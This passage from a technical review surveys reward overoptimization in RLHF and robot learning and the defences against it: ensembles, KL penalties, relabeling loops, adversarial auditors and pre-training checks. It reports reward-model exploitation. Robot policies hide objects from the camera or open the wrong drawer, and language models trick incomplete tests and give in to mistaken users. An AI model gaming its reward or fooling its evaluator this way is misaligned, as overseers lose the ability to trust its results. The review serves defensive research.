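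Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such rules from a single formula. If β is again the price of moving away from the starting policy, the cautious reward is

−β · log(mean of exp(−r/β))

where the mean runs over the plausible values of the reward r, here the members' scores. For large β this is close to the ordinary mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 0.2, the exploit of two members scores 0.69 and the honest success 0.80. Stronger optimization thus calls for more caution. The formula also has an optimistic version, with both minus signs removed, which gives the exploit 0.91. Averaging over uncertainty in that way rewards disagreement.

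### The founding experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these ideas with Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold model stands in for human judgment. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on the gold model's choices. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the choices, since human annotators disagree at about that rate. The five models shared the same data and pretrained network, and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training examples. The penalty was λ times the variance, not the standard deviation.

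The researchers ran best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The final gold scores for ensembles were about 30 percent higher than those for single reward models with clean labels, and about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). Single reward models needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, training on the ensemble's mean score raised the variance of its members' scores about 2.5-fold, while training with the variance penalty raised it by about 20 percent. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and better than ensembles of three.

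Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using mostly human judgments. They pretrained five language models on general text at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

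The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones for summarizing Reddit posts averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when the researchers used one model to choose among new answers, models with a different pretraining seed gave the chosen answers much lower scores than models that shared its pretraining seed did. More than half the time, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of the same 16.

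Pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds. When the largest reward models selected summaries, an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy on 90 percent of prompts, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds and 85.3 percent for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may share the ensembles' mistakes. A separate language model not trained on those preferences also rated ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference here, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum did worse than the alternatives.

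Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can fail with preference models because their training fixes only the differences between scores. Each member's scores for a given prompt can therefore all be shifted by any constant. A member that scores everything 3 points lower than the other members do would set the minimum every time. To counter this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulled the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

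Even the most varied ensembles had errors that all their members shared, and reinforcement learning exploited them. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. People had preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries, and every ensemble member extended that slight preference to lengths the data did not cover, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

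The difference between the two papers may come from the errors they studied. Labels reversed at random leave little pattern for all members to learn, whereas a human preference for longer answers runs through the whole dataset. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each member's error has variance v and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k members has variance

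v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging five members reduces the variance to a fifth of a single member's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance only to 60%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result: as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the one that training on the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one that training on their biased average would produce.

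The drawer experiments contain a shared error between two reward models that different teams trained. On the starting policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues measured these mean scores:

| Reward model | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The average still scores wrong-drawer failures far above the overall mean. Nobody has trained a policy on it, but by the reweighting rule, training would make these failures more common, at least at first.

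### Cheaper and more direct estimates of uncertainty

Running several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same information with less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three separate output layers and reached about the same gold scores as three full reward models. But the three outputs share nearly all their parameters, and the finding that shared pretraining hides errors is a reason to expect this design to miss some errors too.

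Bayesian reward models replace a single setting of the parameters with a probability distribution over settings. One method, which *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) summarizes, fits a bell-shaped distribution over a small set of added parameters. Earlier researchers used the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model to output a distribution of rewards for each answer and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning.

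The penalty can also come from unfamiliarity alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes choosing among a language model's answers by

r − λ · α

where α should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. This is the reverse of a novelty reward. The protection depends on exploits looking unusual to whatever computes α. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement among annotators, and shrinks uncertain scores smoothly instead of subtracting a fixed multiple. Its three annotators are simulated, so it offers little evidence about real human disagreement.

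In robotics, several recent methods withhold reward when a single model is uncertain. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model as a judge. When asked for a plain yes or no, the judge labeled too many failed attempts as successes, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold substantially reduced false positives and made the judge less likely to recognize success.

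In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version that needs one video of a successful attempt. A network compares the robot's last few frames with every short clip of that video and finds the best match. A match halfway through the video counts as 50 percent progress. The robot earns a reward only when it reaches a new high in progress and the match is strong enough to trust. The threshold for trusting a match comes from comparing the successful video with itself.

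The researchers tested this confidence gate on one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth. With the gate, the failure earned half as much reward as the success. Without it, the failure earned 1.89 times as much. Robometer's progress estimates, converted to rewards by the same rule but without a gate, gave the failure 0.88 times the reward of the success. This is only one pair of attempts, but training experiments on two simulated tasks also support the gate's usefulness. Policies did worse without the gate, and also when it was so strict that it blocked useful progress.

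RARM also helped on real robots when practice was limited. After 30 practice attempts, a robot trained with RARM picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 tests, compared with 9 of 30 for a robot rewarded only for success. RARM also gives more frequent rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. A gate also can't stop the model's confident errors. For example, RoboReward's mean score for opening the wrong drawer was 0.95, well above the kind of threshold that VLAW uses.

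### A second camera

Copies of one model all receive the same image, so none of them can detect what the image doesn't show. A second camera can supply the missing information. The clearest evidence that this removes an exploit comes from the Stanford students' simulated gripper, which reached its target far more often once training mixed front and side views.

Other studies measure how well models judge recorded attempts. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested a reward model on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The model judged 83.9 percent correctly with one camera view and 92.8 percent with several, mainly because objects hidden from one camera were visible to another. The gain was smaller in *AnyviewMeter* (2026), which used a fixed camera and a wrist camera on three tasks with cups. Averaging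 a reward model's estimates from the two cameras raised its agreement with the true order of progress from about 0.85 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

Liang and colleagues tested how models respond when a camera view hides part of the task. Five models with a separate input for each camera did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with one good view. A sixth model, which received all the views tiled into a single image, did not improve with the extra cameras. Swapping which camera served as the main one also changed the outputs. None of the 27 systems tested could indicate that the decisive view was missing. When no view showed the task, most of the systems that compared two moments still indicated progress.

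The effect on trained policies is less certain. In *MVR* (2026), a simulated humanoid on a course with heavy occlusion earned an average return of 602 with the task reward alone and 956 with an added reward from several camera views. The comparison doesn't include a reward from a single view, so part of the gain may come from having a visual reward at all. On ten tasks for a simulated arm, adding a wrist camera left average success about the same, at 51 percent compared with 54 percent without it. The camera helped where close contact mattered, as in unplugging a peg, and hurt slightly in some tasks that needed only broad movements.

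### Touch and force

A claw that hovers in front of an object can fool a camera, but a pressure sensor in its fingers would register no contact. A touch sensor can confirm that the robot is holding a cup, but it can't distinguish a tray from a placemat. Touch could work well as a cross-check on the camera because the two sensors' errors have different causes, which makes a single trick less likely to fool both.

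In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model entirely on touch. Sensors on a gripper's two fingers recorded how their surfaces deformed. A network learned to estimate progress from recordings of successful attempts, the same recordings partly run backward, and recordings of failures. When a simulated robot assembled gears, a visual reward model's score rose quickly but stopped rising once the gripper reached the object, while the touch model's score kept rising until the task was finished. Adding the touch reward raised the success rate from 34 to 56 percent for threading a nut in simulation, and from 37 to 97 percent for picking up a cube with a real robot.

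These results show that touch carries useful information, but they don't test whether an agent would exploit the touch model. The real robot learned from a fixed set of recordings, so its policy couldn't search for the model's errors. People had also labeled each recorded attempt as a success or a failure, and those labels remained part of the reward.

How designers combine sensors also matters. Wu and colleagues add the touch and visual rewards to the task reward, so a very high score from one sensor can make up for a low score from another. Suppose a hovering claw scores 0.95 on vision and 0.05 on touch, while a clumsy but real grasp scores 0.45 on each. Hovering wins if the scores are added (1.00 to 0.90), but the grasp wins if only the lower score counts (0.45 to 0.05). Using the lower score throughout a task would penalize a robot for not touching the cup before it could have reached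 it, so designers would have to require contact only at the stages where it should occur.

There is less evidence on force sensing. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) added force and touch terms with fixed thresholds to the reward for a simulated pushing task. Without these terms, the robot sometimes completed the task abnormally, and the touch term greatly reduced this. The added terms may have corrected an incomplete description of the task rather than a sensor error, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned reward models.

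### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty makes large changes in behavior expensive, whatever the reward model's errors are. If an outcome's probability rises from p to q, the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is at least

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

so a firm limit on the divergence guarantees that a rare outcome can't take over completely. The cup robot's false positives make up 2 percent of its first rollouts, and raising them to 50 percent takes a divergence of at least 1.27. But the same limit applies to useful behavior. Raising successes from 5 to 50 percent takes at least 0.83, and a limit of 0.83 would still allow false positives to reach 38 percent. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved and ignores whether the move was an improvement.

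The drawer experiments show this in practice. In the runs that began from their second starting policy, Luo and colleagues measured the KL divergence per decision every ten rounds. They compared training on Robometer alone with training on Robometer's score multiplied by that of the classifier trained on outcome labels. The changes in success and wrong-drawer failures are in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

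| Reward | Round | KL divergence | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Robometer | 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Robometer | 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Robometer | 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| With classifier | 10 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| With classifier | 20 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| With classifier | 30 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| With classifier | 40 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

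With Robometer alone, wrong-drawer failures and success both increased at every checkpoint, although the earliest changes are small enough to be noise. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimization only slows the growth of these failures. With the corrected reward, the policy moved slightly farther from its starting point and success rose almost twice as much, without the added failures.

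Early stopping has the same limitation. It works well when true reward rises, peaks and falls, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, and designers can detect the peak with an independent measure. In the drawer task, success was still rising at the last checkpoint, so a designer who stopped at the highest success rate would have kept that checkpoint, which had the most wrong-drawer failures.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model closer to its original behavior while training it on a fixed set of preferences can amplify reward hacking when the model later learns from its own new answers. The researchers attribute this to answers that differ from the reward models' training data.

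Designers can also limit optimization by using the reward model only to choose among finished attempts. Liang and colleagues point out that this requires only that better attempts score higher, while a reward given throughout training has to remain reliable as training pushes the policy toward its errors. Robometer and RoboReward were good enough for selection. Attempts in the top tenth by final score were about twice as likely to be fully completed as randomly selected ones. Training on those attempts puts less optimization pressure on the reward model than thousands of rounds of trial and error, though repeating the selection many times would bring the pressure back.

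### What caution costs

The compute an ensemble needs depends on how different its members are. Five fine-tuned copies of one network require five fine-tuning runs and five evaluations of every answer. Five separately pretrained networks, which gave better protection, also require five pretraining runs, which is impractical for the largest models. Extra cameras and touch sensors must be installed and calibrated, and they require new training data. Wu and colleagues' touch model covers one task at a time, so each new task generally needs its own demonstrations, although a model trained on placing a box also helped with placing a can.

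Caution can also block improvements. Suppose the cup robot discovers a better way to get the cup onto the tray, such as sliding it up a folded napkin. No training image shows this, and the three classifiers score it 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The mean is 0.82, but the minimum is 0.60 and the penalized mean is 0.66, both well below the honest success at 0.78. Training on either of these lower scores would favor the familiar method. In this example, the new method's scores look much like those of the exploit that works on two members, and no choice of λ can determine which one deserves the reward.

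## Correcting the reward model while the agent trains

A KL penalty slows exploitation but leaves the reward model's errors in place. To remove an error, somebody has to tell the reward model that the outcome it rewards is a failure. Designers can do this repeatedly:

1. Train the policy on the current reward model.
2. Collect rollouts from the trained policy.
3. Have a person label some of them, preferably those with high scores.
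4. Retrain the reward model with the new labels added.
5. Return to step 1.

The cup robot's starting policy leaves the cup on the placemat in 2 percent of rollouts, so a person who labels 20 random rollouts before training has a two in three chance of never seeing this happen. After strong training (β = 0.01), it will happen in almost all of the 20. The person can then label the error that is distorting the policy without having to search for it.

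After one error is corrected, the agent can exploit another. Suppose that one in a thousand of the original policy's rollouts ends with the gripper holding the cup just above the tray, and that the reward model scores this 0.95, the same as the placemat. After the first round of training, about 94 percent of rollouts end on the placemat, 5 percent end with the cup in the air and fewer than 2 percent succeed. New labels then lower the placemat's score to that of a failure. If training restarts from the original policy, successes rise to 25 percent, but the other 75 percent of rollouts end with the cup in the air. A second correction brings successes close to 100 percent. A real reward model has an unknown number of such errors, and retraining can add more, so nobody can know in advance how many rounds will be enough. Without new labels, agents trained on frozen Atari reward models kept exploiting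 the errors they had found.

### Asking about the highest scores

The robots that learned to push a mug, drape a cloth and shelve a book used a small version of this loop. At fixed intervals, the system of Singh and colleagues picked the image sₖ that its classifier rated most likely to show success:

k = argmax log p(success | sₜ), over all steps t since the last question

It asked a person whether the image really showed success, added the answer to the training data and adjusted the classifier.

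A common alternative is to request labels for the images the classifier is least sure of. Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well. They wanted to eliminate false positives, which are failures that the classifier scores highly. Images it is unsure of are often ambiguous failures that the policy has little incentive to reach.

Practice took about 90 minutes and 25 questions with the mug, four hours and 50 questions with the cloth, and three hours and 75 questions with the book. With questions alone, the robot succeeded in 60 percent of trials with the mug, 100 percent with the cloth and none with the book. It solved all three tasks only when the questions were combined with the rule that treats all the robot's own images as failures.

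In the combined method, the system already treats the image as a failure, so only a "yes" answer changes anything, by adding a new example of success. Some of the benefit therefore came from correcting the opposite mistake, in which the classifier learns to reject the robot's real successes.

### Asking before the agent acts

Waiting for the policy to exploit an error is a poor plan if the first exploit could cause damage. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, presented ReQueST, a method that asks about imagined rollouts instead. It uses a model of how the world responds to actions, which the researchers usually trained on random exploration, to compose a rollout τ with the highest value of

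J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the rollout's probability under the world model, J(τ) estimates how useful a label would be, and λ sets how realistic the rollout must be. There are four versions of J. They favor rollouts on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like the rollouts already labeled. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models retrain. The agent starts acting only when the user is satisfied. The search for high predicted reward does in imagination what a planning agent might otherwise do in the world.

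In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. It practiced from the lower left corner, but its final evaluation started in the upper right, close to the trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions followed by good ones farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that positions beyond the goal were good too. The first imagined rollouts with high predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner, and the user labeled them neutral.

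Reddy and colleagues measured false positives as the share of neutral or unsafe positions that the reward model classified as good. These mistakes became rare with ReQueST, while reward models trained on real rollouts continued to extrapolate incorrectly. ReQueST's reward model also correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. The agents trained on real rollouts failed in 75 percent of tests.

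The researchers designed this test to favor imagined rollouts, because an agent starting in the lower left would rarely reach the trap. When practice and test began in the same place, asking about real rollouts worked as well or better. The user was a program with access to the true reward, and the researchers wrote the map's world model by hand. In a racing game with a learned world model, unrealistic rollouts were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when every rollout followed the model's predictions. On the map, leaving out the high-reward questions did not hurt performance, but leaving out the questions based on disagreement did. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking varied questions in advance than for asking high-reward questions.

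### Withholding reward in unfamiliar states

An agent's unlabeled rollouts can also help to show where its reward model is unreliable. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained a second classifier, D, to estimate whether the reward model r can be trusted in a state s. The agent's reward is then

r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, otherwise 0

The states with known rewards, on which r was fitted, serve as examples of reliable predictions. There are no labeled examples of unreliable ones. If D treated everything the agent did as unreliable, it would learn to reject the agent's successes too. *Positive-unlabeled learning* treats the agent's states as a mixture and minimizes

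η · L₁(P) + max(0, L₀(U) − η · L₀(P))

P is the set of labeled states, U the set of unlabeled states from the agent, and η the assumed share of U in which the reward model is reliable. L₁ is the average penalty for failing to mark states as reliable, and L₀ the average penalty for failing to mark them as unreliable. The first term penalizes D for marking reliable states as unreliable. The second estimates the penalty for marking unreliable states as reliable. Since U contains both kinds of state, it takes the penalty on all of U and subtracts the part that comes from reliable states.

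Suppose each mistake costs 1, η is 0.5, and D trusts all the labeled states and 60 percent of the agent's. The second term is 0.6 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.1, so D wrongly trusts a tenth of the agent's states. A real penalty can't be negative, but a network that memorizes its data can push the estimate below zero, and the maximum prevents that. (The published version allows a small negative value because small batches of data are noisy.)

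Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 50 training recordings for lifting a banana-shaped object and 200 for stacking one cube on another. In the lifting task, the method did about as well as training on the true reward and better than all the alternatives, including an ensemble that used the lowest score. In the stacking task, a classifier that treated all the agent's states as unreliable helped at first, but performance later declined. With the positive-unlabeled version, the policy reached the best possible performance.

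The policies trained on the reward model alone had learned to hide things from the camera. In the lifting task, the agent dropped the object and still earned a high reward because the gripper was out of view. In the stacking task, it hid all the objects. These examples are direct evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a learned reward model by manipulating its sensor. The policies received measurements from the simulator instead of camera images, so they lost no information when they blocked the view. Everitt and colleagues predicted a stronger incentive to tamper in such cases. D removed the reward as soon as the gripper left the picture.

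The method depends on η, which should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose it by trial, with 0.5 working best for lifting. D tends to reject good states when η is too low and accept bad ones when it is too high. Unfamiliar successes can also go unrewarded. If the cup robot learned to slide the cup up a folded napkin, it might earn no reward until someone labeled an example.

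### Searching for outputs that score too highly

Researchers can also train a separate policy to attack the reward model. *Adversarial training* adds the outputs that this attacker finds to the reward model's training data. In Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the attacker was a language model that learned to write answers y with a high value of

r₁(y) − λ · r₂(y)

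where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is a second reward model and λ is usually greater than 1. To earn this reward, an answer also had to score above the average for ordinary answers on r₁. The researchers kept answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary one as better, without asking a person. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

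Human judges agreed that 79 to 100 percent of the attacks on three leading reward models had succeeded, meaning the reward model preferred the worse answer. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

Policies that Bukharin and colleagues trained on a corrected reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. The corrected model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, so a test on fixed data would barely have shown the improvement. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The procedure also misses errors that both reward models share. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks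 were too similar to one another.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, added a second network, the auditor. It learns to recognize the attacker's answers from the reward model's internal activations, while the attacker learns to avoid recognition. When the real policy trains, its reward is

r(y) · A(y)^γ

where A(y) is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and γ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. The researchers also used the same attacker's answers simply to retrain the reward model. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

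| Training method | Gives in to a mistaken user | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the auditor's parameters were also fixed at this stage, so the comparison doesn't test whether continued correction helps. A narrower explanation is that the internal activations contain information that the final score loses. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's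 was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits.

If the reward model and the policy keep adapting to each other, they may converge on a shared error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends anchoring such training in outside human preferences or rigorous adversarial competition.

### Correcting a judge with demonstrations

Demo2Reward, a method Gumbsch and colleagues developed for vision-language judges, rewords the judge's instruction without changing its parameters. They used three demonstrations per simulated task and ten for the real robot. They cut each demonstration off at every frame, so a 100-frame recording gives 100 clips, each labeled as finished or unfinished. A second model then proposed 100 successive rewordings of the instruction, and the researchers repeated this search ten times for each task.

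They repeated the search because their objective gives a useless judge nearly the maximum score. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovered after finding one. In the can-moving task, the original instruction scored about 0.749 and the chosen one 1.007. The whole gain came from rejecting more clips in which the task was unfinished, since the judge recognized fewer successes than before.

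In four simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40 percent. Separate searches on the same task produced different wordings that worked about equally well. The correction adds no computation while the policy trains, but the wording stays fixed during that training. The researchers warn that the wording could overfit the few demonstrations and fail when the visual conditions change. Designers could repeat the search with labeled clips of the policy's own failures, making it part of the relabeling loop.

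### Using wrong-object failures as training examples

Luo and colleagues recommend extra training examples, which for the robot that opened the wrong drawer would pair a video of the upper drawer opening with the instruction "open the middle drawer" and a failure label. They also tried a simpler correction, scoring each attempt under both the middle-drawer and upper-drawer instructions and subtracting the upper-drawer score from the middle-drawer score. This ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes, so the existing scores apparently don't contain the information needed to tell the two drawers apart.

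Designers can produce many negative examples by pairing existing videos with new instructions, as Lee and colleagues did for RoboReward. RoboReward still confused the drawers, which suggests that the examples have to closely resemble the actual mistake. An automatically assigned instruction may also happen to describe the video correctly. *CounterAlign* (2026) therefore treats relabeled robot data as unlabeled rather than negative and applies positive-unlabeled learning.

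In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) tested whether deliberately collected failures improve training on a real robot. They adapted Robometer, a reward model that estimates task progress, with failures from four sources: a person guiding the arm through mistakes, a policy's own attempts, videos of a person making mistakes by hand, and a simulation of the scene. The adapted models used only five or ten recordings per task. The robot then practiced removing a lid, stacking cups and pouring, with rewards that combined Robometer's progress estimate and a person's judgment of whether the robot had succeeded.

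Average success was 40 percent with the original Robometer and between 60 and 73 percent with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average and took the most work. Each average covers only 60 trials, too few to rank the sources reliably, but the ones that took less work clearly helped. The original Robometer did particularly badly at stacking, where some cups were already stacked at the start. It estimated about 50 percent progress before the robot had moved anything, and training with it lowered success from 45 to 5 percent.

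*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) also found that models trained only on successes were 26 percent less accurate at telling successes from failures. The paper adds that failures can look very different from one policy to another. Examples collected in advance may therefore miss how the trained policy will fail, which is a reason to keep collecting examples during training.

### Cost, deceptive views and forgetting

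One training run in the drawer task contains 5,040 attempts. At 20 seconds per video, labeling them all would take 28 hours, while labeling 75 of them would take 25 minutes. Luo and colleagues point out that avoiding those 28 hours of work is the reason for using a learned reward at all. Any practical way of correcting the reward model during training therefore leaves most attempts unlabeled and depends on choosing the right ones to label.

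New labels help only if the labeler can see the mistake. Suppose that, from the camera's position, a cup held above the tray looks the same as a cup standing on it. The labeler corrects the placemat error in the first round. In the second, 75 percent of the rollouts end with the cup in the air and the rest end with it on the tray. The labeler marks them all as successes, so the measured success rate is 100 percent while the true rate is 25 percent. Repeating the loop makes this worse, because each round removes only the exploits that the labeler recognizes. The labeler needs information that the reward model lacks, for example from a second camera or from walking over to look. Decoupled approval can remove an incentive to interfere with feedback, but it doesn't improve the labeler's view.

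A reward model can also lose earlier corrections if designers retrain it only on the latest labels. The policy has stopped leaving cups on the placemat, so its new rollouts contain no examples that would keep the placemat's score low. The score can then drift upward until the old exploit is rewarded again.

Singh et al. and Bukharin et al. avoid this by adding new labels to the old ones. Beigi et al. train their auditor partly on stored answers from earlier versions of the attacker. When the store is full, they delete the answers that the auditor now recognizes easily. This keeps the training focused on difficult cases, but the auditor could later forget an exploit whose examples were deleted.

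## Detecting exploitation before, during and after training

New labels can correct an exploit only after somebody has noticed it. The usual metrics did not reveal the exploit in the drawer task, because Robometer looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts and the success rate rose during training.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

A common test of a reward model is its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's 512 drawer attempts at 0.850, which seems good enough to train on.

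They then separated the wrong-drawer failures from the rest. If S stands for successes, W for wrong-drawer failures and N for all other failures, the overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC(S, all failures) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-drawer failures. Here it was 72 out of 424, or 0.17, which gives

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 = 0.850

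Robometer was good at distinguishing successes from attempts that achieved little, but barely better than chance at distinguishing them from attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Attempts that achieved little outnumber wrong-drawer failures so heavily that they largely determine the overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have been 0.76. In the runs that began from the second starting policy, the overall AUROC was 0.813 across 20,992 attempts from before, during and after training, but the AUROC against wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, which is worse than chance.

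The breakdown reveals the weakness but still predicts the effect of training poorly. Suppose successes always score 0.9, wrong-drawer failures 0.6 and plain failures 0.1. The AUROC is then a perfect 1 against both kinds of failure. But if four fifths of the attempts are plain failures, wrong-drawer failures score far above the average, so training will at first make them more common. In the restricted drawer task, the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the later change in wrong-drawer failures, while the difference between those failures' mean score and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with that change.

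### A check on the starting policy

Luo and colleagues turned this difference into a test that designers can run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation's starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

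The last step takes some judgment. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt, so the researchers compared the score for that failure with the mean score of all attempts. In the stacking task, the policy mainly chose between two positions, so they compared the scores for stacking the wrong cube with those for stacking the right one.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. On a physical robot, a person would have to label the videos, but labeling 512 videos at 20 seconds each would take less than three hours. Robometer's scores for the physical drawer trials would clearly have failed the check, since wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 while all trials together averaged 0.10.

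Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and its prediction was right each time. It flagged five combinations, and in those, training on the learned reward produced 5 to 69 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward. The other four showed no such increase. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training.

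A flag indicates the direction of the change but not its size. Robometer alone gave wrong-drawer failures a score of 0.61 and the average attempt 0.32, a gap of 0.29. With Robometer's published recipe, the scores were 0.70 and 0.63, a gap of only 0.07. Yet each reward led to 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than the true reward did.

Nine correct predictions are encouraging, but they come from two tasks and mostly from one reward model. The check also covers only failures that the designers have defined and that the starting policy already produces. If an exploit occurs in one of every thousand attempts, there is a 60 percent chance that 512 attempts won't include it.

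### Watching a second measure during training

Once training starts, designers need a measure of success that the agent isn't trained on. In a simulator, this can come from the exact position of each object. Elsewhere, it may come from hidden tests, a second camera or a person who labels a random sample of rollouts. If the proxy reward keeps rising while this measure levels off or falls, the policy is probably earning reward for something the designers don't want.

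In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests, which a program could also trick into passing it, and used a complete set only for measurement. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. On the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12.

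A widening gap doesn't always mean that the agent is cheating. In this experiment, before tricks became dominant, more of the programs for a period were real attempts to solve the task that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones, which also widened the gap. People have to look at the outputs to tell which problem they have.

Exploitation can also spread without an unusual gap between gains in score and gains in success. In the drawer task, training on Robometer raised the mean Robometer score by 0.137 and success by 10.2 percentage points. Training on the re-rendered frames, which prevented the exploit, raised them by 0.127 and 14.1 points. These similar gains gave no sign that wrong-drawer failures had risen by 10.9 points with the original frames and only 1.9 with the re-rendered ones.

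Success was the wrong second measure here because it does not distinguish between failures, so designers have to count the specific outcomes they worry about. Even the count of wrong-drawer failures was incomplete, because an attempt that opened both drawers counted as a success. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further open, the rise was 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the true reward.

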